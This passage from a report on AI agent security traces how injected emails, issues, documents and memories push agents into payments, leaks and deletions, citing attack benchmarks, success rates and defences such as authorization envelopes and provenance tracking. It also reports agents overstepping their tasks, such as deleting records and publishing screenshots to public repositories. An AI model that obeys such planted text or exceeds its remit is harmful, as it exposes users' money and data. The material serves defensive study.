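| Confidentiality leak: data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | The assistant emails one supplier's prices to another | A supplier's message caused the assistant to include the prices |
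| Jailbreak: a user gets the model to do something its safety training rules out | The clerk persuades it to forge an invoice and send it | Text in a supplier's email overcame the training |
| Honest mistake | It enters £84,000 instead of £8,400 when proposing a payment | The error was in an unchecked summary that the payment relied on |
| Overeager act: the agent does more than the user asked | After paying an invoice, it deletes old supplier records to tidy up | Something in a supplier's email suggested the deletion |

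Siu and colleagues describe a case that is hard to put in one category. The cooking assistant, asked only to find a recipe and order the ingredients, also adds a new skillet to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. They classify this as the agent drifting from its task, an overeager act, since no outside source commanded the purchase. But the recipe's recommendation also influenced how the agent was about to spend the user's money, and the user never accepted that influence. If the operator has put purchases in a high tier and the order goes through without a suitable check, it is also a cross-tier leak.

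The overlap affects the choice of defence. A filter for commands in web pages would probably not flag the recipe, whereas asking the user to confirm each item would reveal the skillet. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them, which makes the problem more manageable but excludes most cases in which a harmless recommendation is enough to cause escalation.

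### What two steps have to share

Influence can pass from low-tier work to a high-tier action only if something connects them. Siu and colleagues describe an agent's next action *a* as a sample from a model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record of the task so far *Tr*, and stored memory *M*:

*a* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*, *M*)

The model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training, determine *f*. They don't change as the model works, so two runs that share only weights can't pass messages to each other. Deleting the first run would leave every input to the second unchanged, which satisfies the noninterference test. A firm could use one model for customer chat and payments without a leak between them if it kept everything else separate. This would change if someone later trained the model on its chat records, because text from customers could then affect the weights.

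However, sharing weights between a model and its checker can weaken a gate, because their errors may not be independent. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of fraudulent emails, and a second model that checks its proposals also misjudges 5%. If their errors are independent, both will fail on 0.25% of these emails. If the checker is the same model and reads the same misleading text, it may misjudge the same emails, leaving the combined rate at 5%. Ji and colleagues cite research in which attackers also compromised the model used as a defence, but this doesn't show how much of the risk comes from sharing weights.

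A shared context is the most direct connection between tiers, and as the fraudulent email showed, text in it can cause a leak without containing an instruction. Kim and colleagues call this kind of attack data injection, because the attacker supplies only false information and the agent acts on it while trying to help. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs the attacker's commands because the user's request seems to require it.

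Memory extends this influence to later tasks that otherwise start with a fresh context. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that stores the details of an invoice on Monday and receives a request to pay it on Tuesday. If the stored account number is false, the agent can follow Tuesday's request faithfully and still pay the attacker.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what the model can do once the earlier text has misled it, though they carry no information about that text. If the firm gave its mail reader a read-only account, a fraudulent email could still produce a false summary, but the mail reader could not change the bank details itself. Two runs with shared credentials can also influence each other through what they write in the same supplier files, even if they never exchange a message.

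One agent's output can influence another agent even when the two share no memory or credentials. Ji and colleagues describe a home with a search agent from an outside developer and a trusted agent that controls the door lock. The search agent has no access to the lock, but its developer has given it hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to unlock the door before each search. The lock agent gets the message and unlocks the door with its own tool. The two agents could run on different models, since the lock agent only needs to accept the request.

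## Shared context and tool chains within one task

Within a single task, low-trust text usually reaches a high-tier call through the shared context. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call it "context flattening" when software places a web page beside the user's request and the developer's instructions.

An attacker's text can enter the context without any action by the model. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of a link that appears in a conversation, including the page's title and description. In a test by Lan and colleagues, the context held private data and the user asked only for a summary of a page. The attacker had placed instructions in parts of the page that readers rarely see, including its description. The agent sent data to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks of its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The test used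 one small model, so stronger models may well do better. Action tiers don't cover automatic previews, because the software fetches them before the model has proposed an action for a gate to check.

### Actions, arguments and facts

Low-trust text in the context can influence a high-tier call in three ways. It can determine the action, as when the fraudulent email led the building firm's assistant to propose new bank details that the clerk hadn't asked for. It can supply an argument of an action the user does want, such as the account number on a payment. Or it can affect the information the model uses to decide whether to act. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant to pay for timber only after delivery, and an email falsely reports that a load has arrived. The assistant then pays the correct amount into the real merchant's account before the timber has been delivered.

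A defence that controls only the choice of action can miss the other kinds of influence. If the firm lets the assistant read mail and pay invoices but never change bank details, it might also check the account on every payment against a list of accounts that the clerk has confirmed by telephone.

| What the email influences | Example | Result if the firm restricts the actions | Result if it also checks the account |
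|---|---|---|---|
| The action | A change of bank details that nobody requested | Blocked | Blocked |
| An argument | A requested payment, but to the criminal's account | Goes through | Blocked |
| The facts | A payment to the real merchant for timber that never arrived | Goes through | Goes through |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes these two defences. A capability gate determines which tools an agent has, while per-call authorization checks whether the user and task permit a particular call with its specific argument values. In the paper's example, an agent can update the account where a merchant receives payouts, and text that the agent reads leads it to propose an attacker's account. Neither a capability gate nor a format check stops the call, because the agent is supposed to have this tool and the account number has the right format.

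A list of verified accounts would stop it, and ScopeGate, the control proposed in the paper, relies on such lists. Mellafe Zuvic adds the condition that nothing on the list may come from a model's output, even indirectly. The building firm's supplier file didn't meet this condition, because the assistant could propose changes to it.

Checking a payment's arguments doesn't reveal whether the reason for the payment is false. When an email falsely says that timber was delivered, every value in the payment for it is correct. The firm would have to compare the claim of delivery with a source that the email can't affect, such as a note signed at the building site. Although an operator can list a payment's arguments in advance, it can't list every fact that might persuade a model to make the payment.

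*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over many steps, measured a related effect. One type of attack, objective drifting, gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a user tells a shopping agent to choose cheaper products, while text in the product pages steers it towards a particular brand. The agent still makes a purchase, as the user wanted, so a list of the tools it used would look normal. These attacks succeeded in 73.7% of cases against GPT-5.1, 15.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

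A filter trained to detect malicious instructions reduced the rate for GPT-5.1 to 7.8% but made no difference for the other two models. Some of the attacks redefined the task or overrode the user's preferences, so much of the planted text probably still resembled instructions. The result for GPT-5.1 may therefore not apply to plain false statements.

### A public issue and a private repository

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public GitHub repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained an attacker's instructions. The agent followed them and copied details from the user's private repositories, including a salary, into a public pull request. All the tools were genuine and worked as designed, so Invariant Labs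 concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by fixing its server.

A similar attack later worked on one of GitHub's own products. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, lets a team describe a routine job in ordinary language and have an agent do it whenever a certain event occurs. Levi, in *GitLost*, an account published by the security firm Noma in July 2026, describes a workflow that replied to issues with comments and could also read the organisation's other repositories. The attack went as follows:

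| Step | What it reads | What it writes | The agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger posts an issue | Nothing | A public issue | The agent hasn't started |
| An automation assigns the issue, which starts the workflow | The new issue | The assignment | The operator's instructions |
| The agent reads the issue | A title and text by the stranger | Nothing | Untrusted and public |
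| The agent opens the README file, an introduction to a project, in each of two repositories | One public file and one private file | Nothing | Untrusted and private |
| The agent replies to the issue | Its context | A public comment containing both files | Untrusted and private, with the private text now public |

The labels in the last column follow Microsoft's analysis of the Invariant Labs attack. Microsoft's software labels an issue from a public repository as public and untrusted, and a file from a private repository as private and trusted. A context that contains both is untrusted and private, in line with Denning's rule for combining classes.

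The agent had permission for every step it took. The workflow was set up to read and reply to issues, and its operator had given it access to the private repository. Through the issue, the stranger controlled one action, opening the private file, and one argument, the text of the comment. The stranger didn't need to make the agent use the comment tool, because it would have replied to a legitimate issue too. A rule about which tools the agent may use would therefore not have flagged the step that published the file.

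In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them stops the leak, but each is useful to some users.

Private data is the easiest to remove. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and an operator must set up further authentication before it can read other private repositories. The leak therefore required the operator to grant that access, which is reasonable if good answers depend on code kept elsewhere in the organisation.

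GitHub offers a filter that limits an agent's exposure to hostile text by removing content according to who wrote it. In public repositories, the default setting admits text from owners, members and collaborators but excludes issues by strangers. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, treats this filter as the main control over what an agent sees. But a workflow that sorts reports from the general public has to relax the filter, which can let in an attacker's issue along with the genuine ones.

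GitHub also restricts what the agent can send out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that Agentic Workflows hold back an agent's writes until it has finished, then check their type, number and content. An operator can, for example, allow comments, limit a run to three pull requests, and have the software remove web addresses and secrets. A single comment quoting a README file could satisfy all of these rules. GitHub (2025) had already added a scanner that looks for secrets in tool calls involving public repositories. Such scanners can recognise an access key by its format, but they can't detect ordinary private prose this way. GitHub had other guardrails against this kind of disclosure, but Levi got past them by varying the wording of the issue.

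Under Microsoft's rule, an agent whose context is both untrusted and private may not post to a public channel, so the software would block the last step whatever the comment contained. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can still finish its task alone. However, the rule also blocks an honest reply if the agent consulted a private file, even if the reply contains nothing confidential. Invariant Labs suggests a simpler rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, which would also prevent it from comparing two public projects.

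A person could have caught either leak by reading the text before the agent posted it. By default, the application in Invariant Labs' demonstration asks users to confirm each tool call, but many choose to always allow the calls and stop watching. The workflow in Levi's test ran automatically, with nobody watching.

### Attempts by cheaper and more expensive models

A gate becomes relevant only after an attack has persuaded the model to propose a forbidden call, and models differ greatly in how often they propose one. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which the attacking text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models, which are suited to high-volume work, and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

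An attempt means that the model issued an unauthorised tool call or produced a unique marker proving it had complied. The tests ran in a sandbox, so no money or real secrets left it. The rates measure how often the models tried, and an operator with good gates would suffer far fewer losses than these rates suggest.

Attempt rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both in the cheaper group, had a rate of 1.000, while the flagships GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had rates of 0.087 and 0.000. But some flagships also had high rates, so an operator should check a model's own results instead of relying on its price.

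The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the means, and grouped the models by their economics, without data on which ones companies use in their products. The models also differ in maker, age and training, so the gap doesn't show that a lower price or smaller size causes more attempts. Still, the gap is a reason for operators to be cautious about letting a cheap model that reads large amounts of outside text also make payments.

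A separate set of tests compared this kind of attack with a crude demand for the same action. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials after the crude demand and in 45.9% when the text presented the action as part of the task. For Gemma 3 12B, the rates were zero and 57.1%. These tests used one author's collection of single-turn scenarios, but they suggest that a model can resist obvious commands and still be vulnerable to text that changes its understanding of what the task requires.

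### Harmless steps with a harmful result

An agent can also do harm through a series of ordinary steps, without reading any hostile text. In September 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how it happened. Developers had asked their agents to show how a product looked before and after a change. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach pictures to a pull request, so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them.

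Taking a screenshot or creating an empty public repository discloses nothing to outsiders. Coding agents routinely upload files to repositories, but here the upload published the file because the agent had made the repository public one step earlier. According to the security company Glow, which discovered the leak, 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' personal usernames, which checks of their employer's GitHub account would miss.

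Li, He and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such chains in *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), with a hostile user instead of hostile text. In one example, the user has the agent compress an important document into an archive, delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and later delete all archives to free up space. Each request sounds sensible, but together they destroy the document.

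The researchers generated and tested the chains automatically:

1. A model plans two to six tool calls, of which only the last does harm.
2. A verifier runs each call in a test environment and repairs any that fail.
3. Another model writes harmless-looking requests that would lead to every call except the last. The requests, calls and results become a ready-made conversation history.
4. An attacking model continues this conversation with the agent under test, and has up to three turns to get it to make the final call.

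The evaluation covered 483 cases in settings such as banking, travel and office work. An attack counted as successful if a judge model found that it had fully achieved its goal. The mean success rate across eight models was 80.0% after one turn and 91.2% after three. The agents recognised the malicious intent and refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

The chain accounts for only part of this success. On 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the final action, without the history, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The history and the extra turns together added the other 22 percentage points. The agents' main weakness in this test may therefore have been a general willingness to carry out harmful requests.

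Two features of the set-up also favoured the attacker. First, the researchers wrote the history of earlier steps, so the agents never chose those steps. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also fabricate a history, for instance by taking over an account. Second, the attacker had full knowledge of the tools and data. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, the success rate against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%. An attacker without a prepared chain succeeded 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged the results, and the researchers ran each test only once.

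AgentLAB's tool-chaining attacks build on STAC's method, but the attacking model has up to 20 turns and rewrites its requests when it stops making progress. The benchmark has 644 cases across all its attack types, in 28 environments. It also includes task injection, in which text planted in emails or web pages leads the agent step by step to an extra, malicious task. The table gives the share of attacks that fully achieved their malicious goal for the four commercial models that Jiang and colleagues tested:

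| Model | Tool chaining | Tool chaining, with a filter on the user's requests | Task injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 64.7% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 48.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection, but almost three-quarters of the tool chains succeeded against it. The two attacks had different goals and turn limits, so these results aren't precisely comparable. A plausible explanation for the gap is that an agent is supposed to do what its user asks. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the user. Li and colleagues make the same point about architectures that separate a trusted request from untrusted data, because in STAC the attacker writes the trusted request. All four models now have successors, which may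 do better.

A hostile user is less of a threat when the agent can harm only that user. If the owner of a document tricks an agent into deleting it, no one else is necessarily harmed, and Jiang and colleagues note that such attackers can reach only their own instance of an agent. The danger is greater when the agent has powers that the user lacks. For example, a customer can't issue a refund from a shop's account, but the shop's support agent may be able to, which makes the agent a potential confused deputy. Someone who takes over an employee's account can also use the agent with that employee's permissions.

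### Why grading each call misses the total

A gate that grades calls one at a time lets a whole chain through if every call *a*ᵢ stays within the limit:

risk(*a*ᵢ) ≤ limit, for every *i*

But the harm depends on what the calls do together:

harm(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

This can far exceed the limit even when each call is below it, because an earlier call can change what a later one does.

When the agent deleted the original document, the archive still held a full copy, so a gate could reasonably treat the deletion as reversible. Deleting the archive then made the earlier deletion irreversible, after it had passed its gate. A fixed scheme might put the bulk deletion in a high tier and ask a person to approve it. But that person would see a request to clear out old archives, with no sign that one of them held the only copy of an important document.

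Reading can have a similar effect, because each new source may reduce the number of people to whom the agent can safely write. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet. After the agent has read both, its replies may contain information from either, so only someone who could read both emails may receive them automatically:

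{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore stops the agent from sending Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could have sent the same reply. A gate that checked only the call would treat both cases as an ordinary reply to a colleague.

Small quantities can also add up, as with the 84 payments of £100 that together matched the timber merchant's invoice. Data can add up in the same way. Lan and colleagues found that splitting a leak across several requests reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73%.

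One possible remedy is to have the model consider the whole conversation before each tool call. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits across the conversation, which reduced STAC's success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third turn, however, the attacker had adapted and the rate had risen to 86.7%. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments worked better by the third turn, when STAC succeeded 78.1% of the time.

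Software can track some things without relying on the model's judgement, such as how much an agent has spent, whether it has read private data, or how many copies of a file remain. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the state of a system before and after an action, and asking the user to confirm destructive actions, though they tested neither. Someone has to decide in advance what to track, and the software has to keep the record for long enough. Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session wouldn't stop an agent that saved private text in one session and published it in the next.

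## Outputs reused by later tasks and other agents

A fresh context for each task removes what the agent has read, but the summaries, categories, risk scores, tickets and code files it has written stay in the organisation's systems, where agents working on later tasks read them as the organisation's own records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term provenance loss for the disappearance of information about where data came from and how it was derived. A claim may survive without that information, but a later reader can't tell whether it began as outside data, a model's inference or an authorised policy.

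### Monday's summary and Friday's payment

Suppose the building firm now separates reading mail from paying invoices. On Monday, the clerk asks the assistant to summarise supplier mail for the supplier files. One email, sent from the timber merchant's hijacked mailbox, gives a new account number with a claim that the bank has confirmed it. The assistant writes that the merchant has a new, confirmed account. On Friday, a second run starts with an empty context and a request to pay the merchant the £8,400 it is owed. The assistant finds the summary, proposes changing the merchant's bank details, and cites the firm's own file as the reason. The clerk approves the change and the payment.

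| | Monday's email | Friday's supplier file |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | The criminal's | The criminal's |
| Apparent source | Someone using the merchant's mailbox | The firm |
| Confirmation | Only the sender's word | Apparently complete |
| Purpose of the task | To summarise mail | Not recorded |

Friday's run never opens the email, so a rule that reduces an agent's privileges after it reads untrusted text would not apply. Separating the tasks has even made the fraud harder to detect, because the email is no longer in the context that produces the payment.

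*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines this loss formally and calls it semantic laundering. If *T*(*t*) is the set of restrictions attached to a text *t*, and a model rewrites the text as φ(*t*), laundering occurs when the new text has strictly fewer restrictions:

*T*(φ(*t*)) ⊂ *T*(*t*)

Under Denning's rule for combining classes, the summary should have been as untrusted as the email. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses the same term for a weakly supported claim that software accepts as an observation because it arrived through a trusted interface. For example, agent software often gives a model's opinion the same standing as the result of a database query if tools return both.

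Even a very short output can affect later actions. A risk score from one to five can't contain an account number, but if the firm calls only suppliers that score above two, an email that lowers a supplier's score to two or below also prevents the call.

One task can affect another through shared files, even if the agents exchange no messages. Cline, a coding agent, had one automated workflow that sorted incoming issues and another that published new releases each night. Willison (2026) describes how both workflows used the same cache, so a prompt injection in the first could affect files that the second loaded and expose the second workflow's publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed another agent, though Cline reported that it delivered no malicious code.

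### Warnings lost in ordinary hand-offs

Information about where a claim came from can be lost even without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what happens when a hand-off keeps a claim but drops the warning that nobody has verified it. Eleven models acted as monitors and decided whether to approve 40 actions that needed authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. A note either attributed the claim of authorisation to another agent and marked it as unverified, or stated the authorisation as a fact.

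Without the warning, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o mini. Six of the eleven monitors approved most of the actions even with the warning. These were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may approve fewer actions.

Hu then measured how often ordinary components lose the warning. Summarisers dropped its meaning in 10–13% of cases, and models that shortened notes for storage dropped it in 36–90%. In a full chain with both components, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the warning reached them intact.

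A better summariser preserved some wording about the verification status 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Hu therefore recommends storing the verification status separately from the prose, as structured data linked to the specific claim.

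However, a structured field doesn't solve the problem if a model fills it in. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated office work with ten models and no attacker. In one scenario, a finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. Several agents pass this information along through a summary, a customer database and an email. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

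The first summary misstated the decision in 3 of 146 cases, whereas the first database entry did so in 43 of 150. The error most often began in the database's status field. A model that has to choose a status can record a manager's inclination as a completed review. The field is a safeguard only if an authorised person sets it or software sets it from a real approval. Wrong information appeared at a hand-off in 96 cases, and later steps kept it from reaching the customer in 60 of them.

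### Delegation without the original limits

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and gives parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that delegation hands over authority as well as data. Surapani and colleagues trace how this can turn a request to read into a payment:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
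3. The text asks for a further action, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service knows which agent called it, but can't tell that the message caused the call or that the user had authorised only reading.

The decisive failure is at the fourth step. The finance agent may make similar payments every day, and without the limit it cannot distinguish this request from a legitimate one.

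According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), agent software gives a sub-agent its task as a user message, even if the text originally came from a tool result. A model trained to trust users more than tool results may then give an outsider's text more weight because another agent passed it on.

Ma and colleagues measured a related failure, again without an attacker. One agent relayed requests to a specialist agent that could read restricted records, including personnel files. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone who wasn't entitled to it. The specialist never asked what the requester was allowed to see, though it could have. In a retest with only one model, the researchers changed the software to pass on the requester's verified permissions. There were no such disclosures in 20 runs, and the requester still received an answer every time.

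A security researcher found a similar path in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product whose agents can find and enlist one another to complete a task. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such systems, describes a test in which a user with few privileges created a support ticket containing hostile text. When an administrator used a ticket-summarising agent on it, that agent enlisted another that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

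By default, the product grouped agents in the same channel into a team and let them discover one another. ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intentional and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who ran the test, told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so a permission check would have allowed the copying. The relevant limit was the administrator's request, which was only for a summary.

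### A check that doesn't rely on the agents

One response is to assume that some agents will pass on bad instructions and to check the final action independently. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using four components. A supervisor, which was ordinary software, assigned work in a fixed order. A researcher gathered information and a validator reviewed the proposed action, both using a Gemma 4 model. An executor carried out the action on a test database. Safin and colleagues ran 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones, three times each.

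The independent check required a signed, single-use token showing that the approval belonged to this particular task, and a written policy permitting the action. In one attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the validator and forged its approvals. In the other, the researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim of approval, and its summary reached the validator without any mention of the source.

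| Attack | Independent check | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |

With a compromised validator, the independent check reduced the share of unsafe tasks executed (the false-negative rate of the whole pipeline) from 100% to zero, even though the validator's review failed every time. The attack with the false document barely tested the check, because the validator rejected every unsafe task on its own. The attack mainly made the validator more likely to reject legitimate work. Adding a model that removed false claims of approval before the review reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the independent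 check stopped all of them.

The researchers also tested each part of the check separately against an attacker who had the secret key for signing tokens. The token alone gave no protection, while the policy alone stopped every unsafe task. A signature can prove who issued an approval, but not that the issuer should have given it. The study didn't test attackers without the key, who would find the token harder to forge.

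In the main tests, the policy mirrored the labels the researchers used to grade the tasks, so its perfect score shows that the software enforced the policy, not that the software could recognise danger by itself. A separate policy that didn't use the labels gave the same result, but the same team wrote that policy too. Both policies checked only the type of action and the resources involved, so, like a capability gate, they might miss a false account number in a payment the clerk had requested.

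### What has to travel with an output

A later check requires the source of each value, the limits the user originally set, and the exact content that someone approved. For Monday's summary, the source record should cite the email and mark the account number as not confirmed by the firm. Recording only that the number came from the supplier file would hide its origin.

The source record must also distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A complete log of Friday's payment would show that the summary led to it, but the log wouldn't be evidence that the account belonged to the merchant, even if it were signed. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) warns that a compromised system can sign a well-formed record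 of something that never happened.

Surapani and colleagues propose recording the user's limits in an authorization envelope, a structured record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and number of further delegations. Each agent may narrow the envelope but not widen it. A request to summarise invoices would come with permission only to read certain messages, even if the finance agent is normally allowed to do more.

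*CAPMAS* (2026) proposes another rule, under which a delegated action may use only the permissions that every participant in the chain holds. If a clerk can read mail and pay, a mail agent can only read, and a finance agent can do both, the result is

{read, pay} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}

This would stop the unwanted payment. But if the mail agent also had permission to pay, the intersection would include payment, even when the clerk asked only for a summary. The rule also stops an agent from delegating work it can't do itself, and such work is often the reason for having specialists. A task-based envelope avoids both problems, provided someone can translate an ordinary request into precise limits.

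Many developers have to build limits on delegated authority themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found that three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't confine delegated authority by default, and that MCP's authorization rules confine it only partly. In a simulation, a compromised sub-agent with the main agent's full credential could take all 8,100 possible actions. With permissions for its own task, it could take an average of 1.5. The simulation specified in advance what each task needed, but real requests don't. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of control.

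Agents need to share a limit on a total, since giving each agent its own copy multiplies the amount allowed. In another of Ma and colleagues' scenarios, several customer service agents each issued compensation within their own limits. In 47 of 60 runs, their combined payments to one customer exceeded the organisation's limit.

### Approval of a file and the files behind it

Software can easily check whether a single file is still exactly what someone approved. It stores a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change, and compares it before the file is used. But files often depend on other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a short file that starts a deployment, while other files determine which permissions the deployment grants. If one of those other files changes after the approval, the approved file still has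 the same digest, but running it now does something else.

Hossen calls the full collection of files that a task is set up to read its authority set. An approval is sound if it covers at least every file in this set, *A*, and exact if it covers nothing more. If *S* is the set of files covered by the approval:

sound: *A* ⊆ *S*; exact: *A* = *S*

Hossen examined 5,251 recorded changes across 20 public software repositories, and 542 of them affected a file in the authority set. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same. These were ordinary changes by developers, not attacks. A single repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without that repository the share was 43.6%.

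The list of files must come from a source that the software can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs or a list that people have reviewed. When Hossen asked two coding agents to identify the files, 59 of 62 records covered everything relevant. But in 16 runs on one deployment, the agents produced five different sets, and two records omitted all the files that defined the infrastructure, with no sign that anything was missing.

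The same principle applies to the building firm. If the clerk approves a payment to "the timber merchant" and the payment software looks up the account afterwards, the approval doesn't cover the account number. The approval should include the account number and become invalid if that number changes. This would prevent later substitutions, but it wouldn't catch a number that was already false when the clerk approved it.

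### The cost of keeping a full history

Most reuse is probably harmless. If Monday's summary notes that the merchant closes early on Fridays, the firm gains little by tracing that fact through every later document. A complete history also requires changing every tool that copies, shortens or combines text, since a single gap can make the rest unreliable. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a defence that ranked information by the trustworthiness of its source. The defence failed completely when false information passed through a trusted tool and took on that tool's rank. It worked again when the information kept its original rank, but the paper leaves building such tracking to future research.

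Permission checks add little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi's check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a model needs to produce an answer. Extra approvals are a larger burden because they take up people's time. In Hossen's repositories, an approval tied to the whole authority set would have needed renewal after about 10% of changes, ranging from 2% to 47% depending on the type of task.

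Accurate provenance can also cause good requests to fail. In Hu's full-chain test, monitors that saw the warning about unverified authorisation rejected between 47% and 100% of the safe requests. When the chain had removed the warning, they rejected none of the safe requests. The warning had therefore made them more likely to reject requests without making them better at telling safe requests from risky ones. Similarly, the ranked-source defence ignored information from low-ranked sources even when it was correct.

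This overhead is a good reason not to track everything equally, but it doesn't justify trusting an output with no history. A lighter approach is to keep detailed provenance for values that can end up in high-tier actions, such as account numbers, recipients and permissions, and to treat such a value as untrusted if its history is missing. Surapani and colleagues suggest grading delegation in a similar way, with narrow permissions and logging for low-risk reading, checks by the receiving service for medium-risk operations, and renewed human approval for payments and deletions.

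For the building firm, this could mean phoning a supplier whenever its bank details change, which happens rarely, without checking the rest of the summaries. But these calls would not catch a false report of a delivery.

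## Memory shared between tasks

On Friday, the building firm's assistant found the false account number by opening the supplier file. Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of notes that software can search and add to the context of a new task. An email from March can then affect a payment in June even if nobody opens a file. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a study of these attacks, notes that an agent may keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original text is gone.

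### How a remembered sentence loses its source

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the work, such as a supplier's opening hours. Experience memory records what the agent did before and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up, so an error there affects its actions most directly.

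Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe writing and reading memory with two equations:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

In the first session, the input *U* is the user's request plus any attached document. A memory writer *W* turns the session into new entries and adds them to the store *M*. In a later session, a retriever *R* selects entries that suit the new request *U*′, and the model *G* uses the request and those entries to produce an answer or action *y*. The document appears only in the first equation, so if *W* didn't record the document's author, *G* has no access to that information later.

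The agent may write the memory itself, using a memory tool, or a separate model may review the conversation and write it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the separate model received only the user's request and the agent's reply, not the document, so it could not check which statements had come from the document.

When a conversation approaches the context limit or a session ends, many agents replace the history with a summary, which removes more detail. This step is called compaction. Dash and colleagues found that the instructions for it typically don't direct the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. Wang and colleagues warn that memory may also preserve a weak inference as if it were a stable fact.

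Retrieval usually depends on similarity. Software converts each memory *m* and the new request *q* into lists of numbers, *e*(*m*) and *e*(*q*), that represent their meaning, and returns the memories with the highest scores:

score(*m*, *q*) = cos(*e*(*m*), *e*(*q*))

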